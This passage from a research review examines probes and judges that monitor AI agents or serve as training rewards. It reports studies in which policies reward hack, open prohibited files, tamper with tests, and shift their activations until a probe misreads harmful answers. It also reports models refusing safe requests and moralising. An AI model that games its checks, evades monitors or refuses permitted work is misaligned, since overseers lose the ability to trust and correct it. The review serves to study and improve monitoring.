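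The monitor must also save more tokens than were used to collect its labelled runs. If collecting them used as many tokens as D ordinary runs, and the monitor saves a fraction s of each run's tokens but uses a fraction m itself, it breaks even after D / (s − m) runs. With D = 800, s = 0.45 and m = 0.01, that is about 1,820 runs. Ruan and colleagues did not measure savings in time or money. They also did not test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would solve more tasks. According to the replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, that would take a much more accurate monitor. Acting on good predictions can even lower an agent's success rate. Gao cites a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which this could happen with interventions based on a critic with an AUROC of 0.94.

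### How many alarms are right?

If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches 80% of failures but also flags 10% of successes, it will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About 30% of its alarms will be correct, so an overseer would have to inspect more than three flagged runs, on average, to find one failure. The monitor would also miss 10 failures.

As with the robot alarms, precision (the share of alarms that are right) falls quickly as failures become rarer. The figures for this monitor are below.

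| Failures per 10,000 runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 50 | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| 5 | 4 | about 1,000 | 0.4% |

With 50 failures in 10,000 runs, the monitor would have to catch 80% of failures while flagging no more than about 0.1% of successes to bring precision back to 80%. A high AUROC does not guarantee this, because it averages over all thresholds, including many where false alarms are far too frequent.

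Gao tested monitors on four datasets, setting thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. One monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those requests at the 5% setting. Another predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC on individual attempts was 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

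The fourth dataset is the only one about task failure. A Qwen agent with 7 billion parameters operated customer-management software through a browser, and a probe read its activations before each action. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.850 for a monitor that used the visible text and a larger model's forecasts. Adding the activations to that monitor gave no clear improvement. But the calibration data contained only 23 independent tasks with successful runs. To be 95% confident that false alarms stay within a rate α, one needs at least

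ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

successes, which is 59 for a 5% rate and 29 for 10%. Gao's procedure therefore set no alarm at all. For a rate of 0.1%, the minimum would be 2,995 independent successes.

Checking a run more often usually raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a run with ten checks has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance of at least one, or about 40%. The chance could be as low as 5% if the false alarms always coincided, or as high as 50% if they never did. An overseer therefore has to measure false alarms over whole runs, as Ruan and colleagues do with lost successes.

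### Saving computation and catching dangerous failures

A monitor meant to save computation can miss many failures and still be useful. Each failure it catches saves some tokens, and each one it misses uses no more tokens than it would have without the monitor. When the signal is weak, the cascade that Ruan and colleagues built stops no runs, so it doesn't cut off successful ones. The same behaviour is a weakness for safety oversight, because a monitor that never raises an alarm lets every dangerous run continue.

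The training labels are a deeper problem. In TextCraft and WebShop, the environment labels each run a success or a failure, and failure often means that the agent got lost or used the wrong format. A probe trained on such runs may learn to detect signs of confusion. An agent that deliberately leaves out a safety check, or hides a mistake it has noticed, may show none of these signs. If an agent reward hacks by tampering with a test so that its code passes, the run enters the training data as a success. More data of this kind would train the probe to classify such runs as successes more reliably.

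Training on examples of bad behaviour also has problems. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of using activations to predict a model's harmful output or tool use, including one in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. All three gave negative results. As the title suggests, a signal can respond to a situation in which harm is likely without showing what the model is about to do. Task difficulty poses a similar problem. A test of such a signal would have to compare harmful and harmless runs in the same situation.

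Researchers can stage such runs, but staged misbehaviour may be easier to detect than real misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors the coding agents it uses internally, and its latest monitor had a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says this test is easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects.

### Probes in production

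Anthropic and Google have both described probes they built for live products. Anthropic runs a linear probe on every exchange while Claude writes its answer, to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system blocks or allows it based on a weighted average of the two scores.

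Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 of the probe's alarms led to a refusal. Such low precision is workable here because an alarm only triggers a second check. The probe would be unusable if each alarm ended a conversation or called in a person. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation. The errors of the probe and the classifier were also more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers, so the combination was more accurate than either alone.

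*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a language-model judge at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to the judge gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Because attacks are very rare, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the threshold. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. Anthropic also uses probes to flag possible misuse of Claude Opus 4.6 in real time, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*.

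These systems show that a company can run probes cheaply on a very large scale and combine them with a judge, but none of them concerns task success. They provide little evidence about how accurate a success probe would be, because whether a run succeeds depends on what the particular agent can do, while a request for help with a weapon is dangerous whichever model receives it.

### When the model or its tasks change

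A probe trained on one version of a model may work less well after an update, and companies update their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related targets on two open models, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Storing the weights with less precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. The frequency of such drops also varied by target. They affected 57% of the probes for personal information and 8% of those for refusals.

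*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests lowered ordinary probes' AUROC by roughly 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

The information usually survives an update, but along a different direction in the activations. Duan recovered most of the lost performance by retraining the probes on the updated models. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no new labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

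New kinds of input can reduce a probe's accuracy as much as a new model can. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. A probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of text instead missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Both were trained only on shorter prompts. Agents' runs are also long, so averaging could easily hide one disastrous step. Thresholds can also become unreliable on new cases. In Gao's test with planted instructions, a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% on new cases. Ruan and colleagues recalibrated their monitor for each environment and did not test whether it would work in a new one without recalibration.

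Updating a model can also make a success probe's labels out of date, because the new model may succeed where the old one would have failed. Realigning the probe would not fix this, so the overseer has to collect new runs. Labels for harmful requests don't have this problem, because a harmful request is still harmful after an update.

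## Can a success signal serve as a reward for training?

A success signal can serve as a training reward, and researchers have improved both robots and language models this way. In the best robot result, the success rate rose from about 62% to 87%. But the signals work best on tasks similar to the data they were built from, and judge models still get roughly one in four verdicts wrong in new settings. Errors do more harm in a reward than in a monitor, because training makes a policy repeat whatever earns a reward.

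Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In mathematics and programming, a program can often supply the score by comparing the answer with a known one or by running tests. Most other tasks have no automatic check. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process for robots, in which engineers define a reward, train a policy, identify the unwanted behaviour it has learned and patch the definition. Even a perfect reward definition takes a lot of engineering to measure in the real world. Du and colleagues point out that it is unclear what success means for a request such as "generate an entertaining story".

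An external judge can supply the reward by scoring a recording of each attempt, and it works with any policy. Researchers can also train the policy itself to predict whether it will succeed or how many steps remain, or they can score attempts with a probe on a model's activations. A probe takes very little computation but requires open weights and labelled examples.

### What false positives do to a reward

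Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 100 of them succeed. A detector accepts all 100 successes and 5% of the 900 failures, which is 45. It therefore rewards 145 attempts, and 45 of those (31%) are failures. In general, if a share π of attempts succeed and the detector accepts a share f of failures, the share of rewarded attempts that are failures is

(1 − π)f / (π + (1 − π)f).

| Attempts that truly succeed | Rewarded attempts that are failures, if f = 5% | If f = 20% |
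|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 95% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 2% |

So the same detector gives a much worse reward signal early in training, or on hard tasks, than it does for a policy that already works.

How much this matters depends on the training method. Filtered imitation trains a policy to copy every accepted attempt, and about a third of those would be failures. Reinforcement learning is less affected because it compares attempts. With f = 5%, a success always receives a reward of 1 and a failure receives 0.05 on average, so training still favours success.

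Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured this tolerance by training Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and corrupting the test results. They used GRPO, a common method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training gives each attempt i an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

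Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If an error flips every result r in a group to 1 − r, every advantage changes sign. When this happens with probability p, an advantage A has an expected value of (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2 that is 0.6A, so training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. In the experiment, the average loss was less than one percentage point with 20% noise of this kind and about two points with 30%, although given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

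Those errors were random, and the researchers drew new ones each time a problem came up, so no type of wrong program was always accepted. Real judges make more systematic errors. When a language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests and 0.487 before training. With one training run per judge, we can't tell which of the smaller judge's errors lowered the score.

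A policy could learn to exploit some verifier errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately introduced one in a task where the model has to replace every digit of an input correctly but the verifier checks only the last one. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, but it gives full reward whenever the last digit is right, even if all the others are wrong.

### External judges

In 2023, Du and colleagues treated success detection as answering a yes-or-no question about a video, such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on clips that people had labelled, and measured its balanced accuracy, on which guessing gets 50%. In a simulated household, the model scored 83% to 85% on familiar tasks, close to the 88% that people reach, which is limited by how often they disagree. On unseen tasks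 it scored 59.3%. On first-person videos of everyday activities, it scored 99% on its training data and 62% on new videos.

Du and colleagues also used the detector to choose demonstrations for a robot arm to copy. The resulting policies inserted or removed gears in 55% to 75% of trials. In a harder test with the largest gear, the policy succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 33% for one trained with a specialised detector. The specialised detector was more accurate (99.1% against 95.0%), so the small difference in accuracy had little visible effect. But Du and colleagues ran only 100 trials per policy and did not compare the results with those of a policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations.

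Judges have improved since then, but they still have trouble outside familiar settings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Performance depended mainly on what a judge had to see. Gemini scored 0.90 on a source where the outcome was usually visible from how objects moved, but no model in the main comparison scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two small parts are in contact.

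Five of the thirteen were specialised failure detectors, and all five scored lower than the general models they were built from, though in two cases the difference was negligible. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored nearly as well. *FailBench* tested it on 30 successes and 30 failures from its own data source, and it labelled 28 of the successes and all 30 failures as failures.

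The stronger general models tend to make the opposite mistake of accepting failures, which is the dangerous one in a reward. Gemini accepted 18 of 30 scripted kitchen failures in the main test and 13 in a later run with other settings. Navasardyan and colleagues also informally read some of only one model's reasoning, that of Gemma-4-31B, the best open model. It often identified what was unclear and then answered "success" anyway. When a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. More reasoning doesn't seem to help, since the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

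A month later, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reported 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 held-out runs of one robot model, the low-cost SO-101 arm. RoboJev is a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned on 52,598 robot episodes. It takes as input ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. Its score is the probability of "true" rather than "false", much as in *TOPReward*.

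| Judge | SO-101, 268 runs | Unseen labs and robots, 459 runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, four frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, four frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The two studies are consistent. *FailBench* averages over many sources, and in new settings RoboJev performs about as well as the best judge there. RoboJev leads on the SO-101 partly because its training data included 1,388 episodes from the benchmark that supplied the test. That training added seven points on the SO-101 and nothing elsewhere. On 80 SO-101 runs of two tasks absent from the robot training, RoboJev scored 92.5%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3%.

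Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because models without this training also scored above 90% on the SO-101. *FailBench* includes runs from the same benchmark, and on those runs Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.71 and Gemma-4-31B 0.78. The models in Chen's study are newer and probably better. But the *FailBench* sample may also be harder, because it contains only runs of the benchmark's most successful policy and balances successes and failures within each task. Chen's test mixes seven policies, so a judge could do well partly by recognising the weak ones. This is a version of the problem with pooled scores for probes, and neither study measures how much it affects the scores here.

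Training a critic on a policy's own failures clearly helps it judge progress. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two frames showed more progress, where a gripper might be misaligned by a millimetre. In a simulated kitchen, Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a policy's own successes and failures was right 93.6% of the time. Training that model only on successes lowered its accuracy by 26% on pairs that compared a success with a failure. Using this critic to choose between possible actions while the robot worked raised success by 11% on real tasks, but the paper did not use it as a training reward.

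Chen has not trained a policy with RoboJev either, although the software to do so exists and 1,000 verdicts cost about $0.19 in computing. If RoboJev errs equally often on successes and failures, and 10% of attempts succeed, the false-positive formula suggests that about 31% of the attempts it rewards on the SO-101 would be failures. In the unseen labs, about 71% would be.

### Predicting the steps that remain

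Ghasemipour and colleagues avoided a separate judge by training a robot policy to estimate how far it is from finishing. They trained PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on human demonstrations to imitate the movements and to predict how many time steps remained until the goal. These predictions need no extra annotation, because the correct number can be found by counting back from the step where the demonstration reached its goal.

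Let d(o, g) be the expected number of remaining steps, given the camera images o and the goal g. The reward for one step is

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

If the estimate falls from 20 to 17, the reward is 3. If the robot drops a peg and the estimate rises from 17 to 30, the reward is −13. The attempt counts as a success once the estimate is very small. The researchers found this test for success much more reliable than training the model to classify success directly.

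The formula has a natural interpretation in terms of value. If every step before the goal costs 1, the value of a state is V = −d, and the reward is the change in value from one step to the next. The "dopamine neurons" that Xu and colleagues used to guide a search predict a similar quantity. Without discounting, the rewards in a run add up to d at the start minus d at the end, so a robot gains nothing by moving away from the goal and back again. The researchers did discount later rewards, by a factor γ of 0.9 per step. The reward then splits into

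r = (1 − γ)V(oₜ₊₁) + [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)].

The term in square brackets is a standard form of reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The remaining term favours states near the goal. But the model learned d from demonstrations, so d estimates how soon the human demonstrators would finish from a given state, and the robot may take much longer.

During practice, one copy of the model controlled the robot and learned, while a frozen copy computed the rewards and decided when an attempt had succeeded. One person could supervise several robots, stepping in mainly when a block fell off the table.

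| Task | Success before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks, real robots | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Pushing a banana, real robots | 63% | 85% |
| Pushing blocks in simulation, after training on real robots | 22% | 59% |

The real block-pushing robots needed only about 3% more episodes to achieve this. In simulation, practice that added 10% to the robots' time raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. The robots also learned to push a banana, which spins when pushed in the wrong place, even though the robot data contained no bananas. After about eight hours of practice, they had learned to push it at the middle or the tips. The reward depends heavily on what the model learned before it saw any robot data. When demonstrations were scarce, reward models with the same architecture but no pretraining gave hardly any improvement.

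This result is better evidence that a success signal can serve as a reward than anything from external judges, because the researchers trained policies with the signal and measured large gains. Google DeepMind finished the work in April 2024, so current models might do better. However, the researchers trained the model to output this prediction, so the result doesn't show that a policy contains a usable success signal without such training.

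The method is also limited by its cameras and demonstrations. In a simulated task where one arm pushes a peg into a socket, the cameras could not show whether the peg had gone all the way in, so the researchers had to add a small reward from the simulator when it had. They also found that success rates can fall if practice continues after they peak, so someone still needs an independent measure of success to know when to stop.

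Another weakness is that labels derived from time can confuse elapsed time with progress, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. When a person fumbles and recovers during a demonstration, the number of remaining steps keeps falling through the mistake, so the labels count the fumble as progress. To correct this, they marked the errors in 3,156 robot episodes and set the progress target to fall during each error and rise again afterwards. Such data is scarce, with only 18 marked errors in their 1,953 parcel-handling episodes. Every episode in the collection also ends in success, so a model trained on it has no examples of permanent failure to learn from.

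### Rewards from activations

A reward has to separate attempts at the same problem, and many success probes are weakest at this. If a probe measures only how hard a problem is, it gives every attempt in a GRPO group the same score, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. A high AUROC across many problems therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will work as a reward.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of an activation-based reward. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as law and biology. Checking such claims normally takes a large model with web search. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a set of training examples this way, then trained four probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from the original Gemma model's activations.

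One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When that estimate is high enough, the model being trained gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim. The last two probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate the probability that the model has dealt with the false claim properly. The reward is this probability multiplied by two ratings from the original model, for how readable and how relevant the response is.

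After 360 training steps, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 points of this reduction to the model making fewer false claims initially, 13 to retractions and corrections, and 35 to inserting those into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more careful. Much of the gain doesn't depend on training, since the original model made about 31% fewer false claims when given the same monitoring and insertions. The full system also generates 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and uses the probes to choose one, so training and this selection together seem to account for a little under half of the 58%.

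The 10-point reduction is the clearest effect of training on the reward, and the researchers ruled out some obvious ways to get it without a real improvement. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final grades. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes could have learned the same mistake, and the evaluation would count that as an improvement. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this concern.

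The probes also did well at choosing among responses, which is close to what a reward has to do. The researchers took 256 responses to the same false claim and selected the best one, either with the probes or by having Gemma grade its own responses from 1 to 10. The responses chosen by the probes resolved the false claim nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen by Gemma's grades. So the activations contained information about which response was better that was missing from the grades.

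The main practical argument for this kind of reward is its low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. A judge is still needed, because the probes learned from Gemini's verdicts. They are best understood as a cheap copy of an external judge that uses what Gemma already represents. The reward probes also run on the frozen original model rather than the one being trained, which makes it harder for training to weaken them.

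It is unclear how far this extends to task success. Checking whether a sentence corrects a false claim is a narrow task that concerns text already written, and the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples. Probes for an agent's success would probably give a reward too weak to train on, at least early in a run.

Other work derives rewards from activations without a separate judge. *Silence the Judge* (2026) clusters the activations from a group of attempts at a mathematics problem and computes rewards from their geometry. Training was about twice as fast as with GPT-4o as the judge, with equal or better accuracy. However, training with a simple program that checks answers took about as long. The method therefore saves time only where no such program exists, and the experiments used mathematics problems, which a program can check. On open-ended tasks, a reward based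 on clusters could also give high scores to a mistake that most attempts share.

A probe that mostly measures a problem's difficulty can still be useful in training. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a baseline, the model's expected reward on the problem, so that training responds to whether an attempt did better or worse than usual. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, a success counts as 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a failure as 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. GRPO estimates the baseline by averaging the rewards from several attempts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) instead predicts it with a probe on the model's activations, while an ordinary verifier still decides which answers are right. If the baseline depends only on the problem, an inaccurate one makes training noisier but doesn't change its average direction, so the probe can be wrong without rewarding failures. This doesn't automatically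 hold for the probe in this study, because it also uses activations from the model's reasoning.

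## What happens to the signal when a policy is trained against it?

Training a policy against an internal signal can improve its behaviour, but it often makes the original probe less reliable. This effect is greatest when training can directly adjust the activations that the probe reads. In most experiments so far, a newly trained linear probe could still recover the information. Those experiments used probes for prohibited actions, harmful answers and dishonesty, so applying their results to probes for task success requires some extrapolation.

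### Three ways to raise a score

Suppose a coding agent is rewarded whenever a probe on its activations gives a high probability of success. Training can raise that probability in three ways. The agent can write better programs, it can write programs that are no better but that the probe already overrates, or its activations can change so that the same programs get higher scores.

A policy can raise any reward, including one from an external judge, by writing better programs or by writing programs that the reward overrates. A shift in activations is a problem only for internal signals, because the same weights produce both the behaviour and the evidence about it. An external judge has its own weights, so the agent can influence its verdict only through what it writes or does. Internal signals can also move without being rewarded, as when preference training shifted the value axis in Qwen3-8B.

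Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show where the pressure on activations comes from. Let c be the penalty that a run receives from a probe, and π(run) the probability that the policy produces that run. Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient of the average penalty, which has two parts:

∇E[c] = E[c × ∇log π(run)] + E[∇c].

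The first part makes heavily penalised runs less likely. The second changes the activations so that a run with the same text gets a smaller penalty. Researchers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number, as reinforcement learning normally does with rewards. The activations still change as the weights change, but training no longer pushes them directly towards a lower score.

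In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) detect a shift by running the probe on the same text twice, first with the original model's activations and then with the trained model's, and subtracting the first score from the second. Because the text is identical, any change must come from the activations. If a cheating answer scores 0.9 with the original model and 0.6 with the trained one, the shift is −0.3.

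A signal can also keep rising while the policy gets worse. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a method whose only reward is self-certainty, which measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. The policy's own weights produce this signal too, although it comes from the model's outputs. Accuracy on mathematics rose at first and later declined in all three models. In the reported runs for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the validation problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept increasing.

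Their alternative rewards a response only if it beats at least three quarters of the other attempts at the problem when compared at several levels of certainty. Its final models were 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the older method's best versions. Using the same signal more strictly therefore delayed the problem, at least for the length of these runs.

### Penalising a direction in the activations

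Fel and colleagues tested whether a penalty on activations could stop a model from cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on an agent version of Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle in which Lee and colleagues found heads that check an answer. The agent reads the available numbers from a file and submits expressions. Its prompt gives a range that contains the target and prohibits opening a second file, which contains the exact target. Solving the puzzle on attempt n earns 0.8 + 0.2/n, so an agent that knows the target earns more by needing fewer attempts.

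The researchers built a direction for prohibited actions in two ways. One was a logistic probe trained on the model's own permitted and prohibited tool calls. The other was a difference in means between correct and cheating solutions to unrelated software tasks. They took M, the highest value along the direction at any point in a run, and changed the reward r to

r′ = r − λ × (M − average M of the group) / (standard deviation of M in the group),

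where λ is at most 0.4. A run one standard deviation above the average of its group of 32 therefore loses up to 0.4.

Without the penalty, the share of runs that opened the prohibited file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Penalising either real direction nearly eliminated peeking in about ten updates, and the share of puzzles solved without peeking reached 96% to 98%. Removing the runs that peeked before each update worked in only one of three training runs.

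The study calls this solving "honest", but the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the policy could learn that pattern instead of opening the file. The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles with a prohibited file containing the best move. This is a better test because the models had not trained on chess.

| Model tested on 512 chess puzzles | Opened the file | Solved without opening it |
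|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Trained on Countdown without a penalty | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the policy's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model's activations | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Preventing peeking does not fully explain the 71%. The original model would have reached at most 56% even if it had honestly solved every puzzle on which it peeked. The rest must come from some other improvement, perhaps from practice at using files and tools.

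It is less clear why the frozen model gave the best result. The paper calls this reader Qwen3.6-35B in its setup and the "frozen base" in its results. If it was the larger model, it may have done best because it was a better reader, not because it was frozen.

### What a probe could still read

After training, Fel and colleagues fed the original model's runs through the trained policies and applied the original probe to the new activations. They then trained a new linear probe on the same activations. They did the same in a second experiment, where they trained two models to give fewer harmful answers.

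| Training | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, gradient passes through the score (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Countdown, score used only as a reward (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, gradient passes through the score, 50 updates (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
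| Harmful answers, gradient passes through the score, 400 updates, Mistral 7B (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

When researchers used the harmfulness probe only as a reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. How the score entered training therefore mattered more than whether researchers used it at all. The most worrying result is the AUROC of 0.30 after 400 updates. At that point the original probe usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones, so an overseer would have done better to reverse its rankings.

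The Countdown figures come from runs that the original model wrote, in which the cheating takes a familiar form. On these runs, the trained policy's activations still distinguish the cheating, but both probes might fail to detect cheating from the activations of a policy that had learned to cheat in a new way.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) compared fixed probes with probes retrained after every update. Both kinds read the policy's activations as they changed during training, and gradients passed through both. With fixed probes, the training penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With retrained probes, harmfulness dropped substantially. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type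 of probe.

Newly trained linear probes still worked on the models trained this way, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before training. But the penalty doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The models trained against harmfulness explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often reinterpreted the request as something harmless or produced broken text. The models trained for honesty remained coherent.

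Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with a reward from a frozen copy of the original model. This reward cut harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for their version of the retrained probes. However, models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for the retrained probes. With longer training, the frozen-copy models gave long moralising answers or repeated refusals, which also received low harmfulness scores. Because the copy was frozen, the policy could not shift the activations behind the reward, but it could still find unhelpful text that scored well. Each setting was run only once.

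### Which monitor designs held up

Wong and colleagues tested more designs and repeated each experiment ten times. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming, medical advice and short biographies, each with a reward that the model could exploit. Most comparisons used programming, where the model could get full marks without solving the problem. They counted a training run as hacking if exploitative answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its initial level.

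The first experiments applied a fixed penalty whenever a monitor raised an alarm. One monitor was a probe trained on data from other tasks, and the other was Qwen3 235B acting as a judge. Most training runs still ended in hacking. By contrast, simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

Random errors do so little damage because hacks still earn less on average than honest attempts. In a worked example, a correct answer earns 3.5 points, including 0.5 for code that compiles, and the penalty for a detected hack is 3. If a simulated monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25. But a real monitor's errors follow patterns, and a policy that finds answers the monitor usually misses can earn nearly 3.5. A monitor's accuracy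 before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

The policy first exploited errors the probe already made. Its activations shifted later, when hacking was already common. This happened even though no gradient passed through the probe, so using the probe's score only as a reward does not guarantee that the probe will stay valid.

| Design | Hacking in the programming task | Shift in activations |
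|---|---|---|
| Small penalty, or an alarm that rarely goes off | Not reduced | – |
| Double-weight penalty in proportion to the probe's score | Hacking fell, but 40% of training runs collapsed into wrong answers | Severe in the collapsed runs |
| Dropping flagged answers from training | Some remained | None |
| Probe trained on this task's hacks, same order of training data | None | None |
| The same probe, new order of training data | Suppressed | −0.32 |
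| Easier problems, no monitor | 60% of training runs, against 100% on hard problems | – |

Stronger penalties reduced hacking but tended to increase the shift, although the correlation with the shift was weak (−0.24, against −0.65 with hacking). A probe trained on the task's own hacks worked best. But to avoid any shift, the researchers had to repeat the training runs that had supplied the hacks, which would be impractical for a large model. (The tests of this probe also used easier problems, which reduce hacking by themselves.)

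Dropping flagged answers is the most useful compromise for a probe. It removes the incentive to lower the score of any particular flagged answer, but the policy can still learn from answers the probe misses. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a similar filter for reasoning written for show. A correct run that scores above the probe's threshold earns no reward and does not directly affect the update, and no gradient passes through the probe.

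The original probe lost little performance in Fel and colleagues' Countdown experiment when they used its score only as a reward. This may be because they standardised scores within each group, so lowering every run's score by the same amount did not change any run's reward. With a fixed alarm threshold, the same shift can move a whole group of runs below it. The studies also used different models and probes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

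Wong and colleagues then combined their best choices. They used more sensitive alarms and easier problems, and either added filtering to the probe or used a stronger judge. In medical advice, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In biographies, the improved judge reduced it by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the policy's training.

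### Learning what the evaluator accepts

Training can also create a more detailed success signal. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with incomplete tests. They used a complete set of tests, which played no part in the reward, to measure whether the programs worked. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

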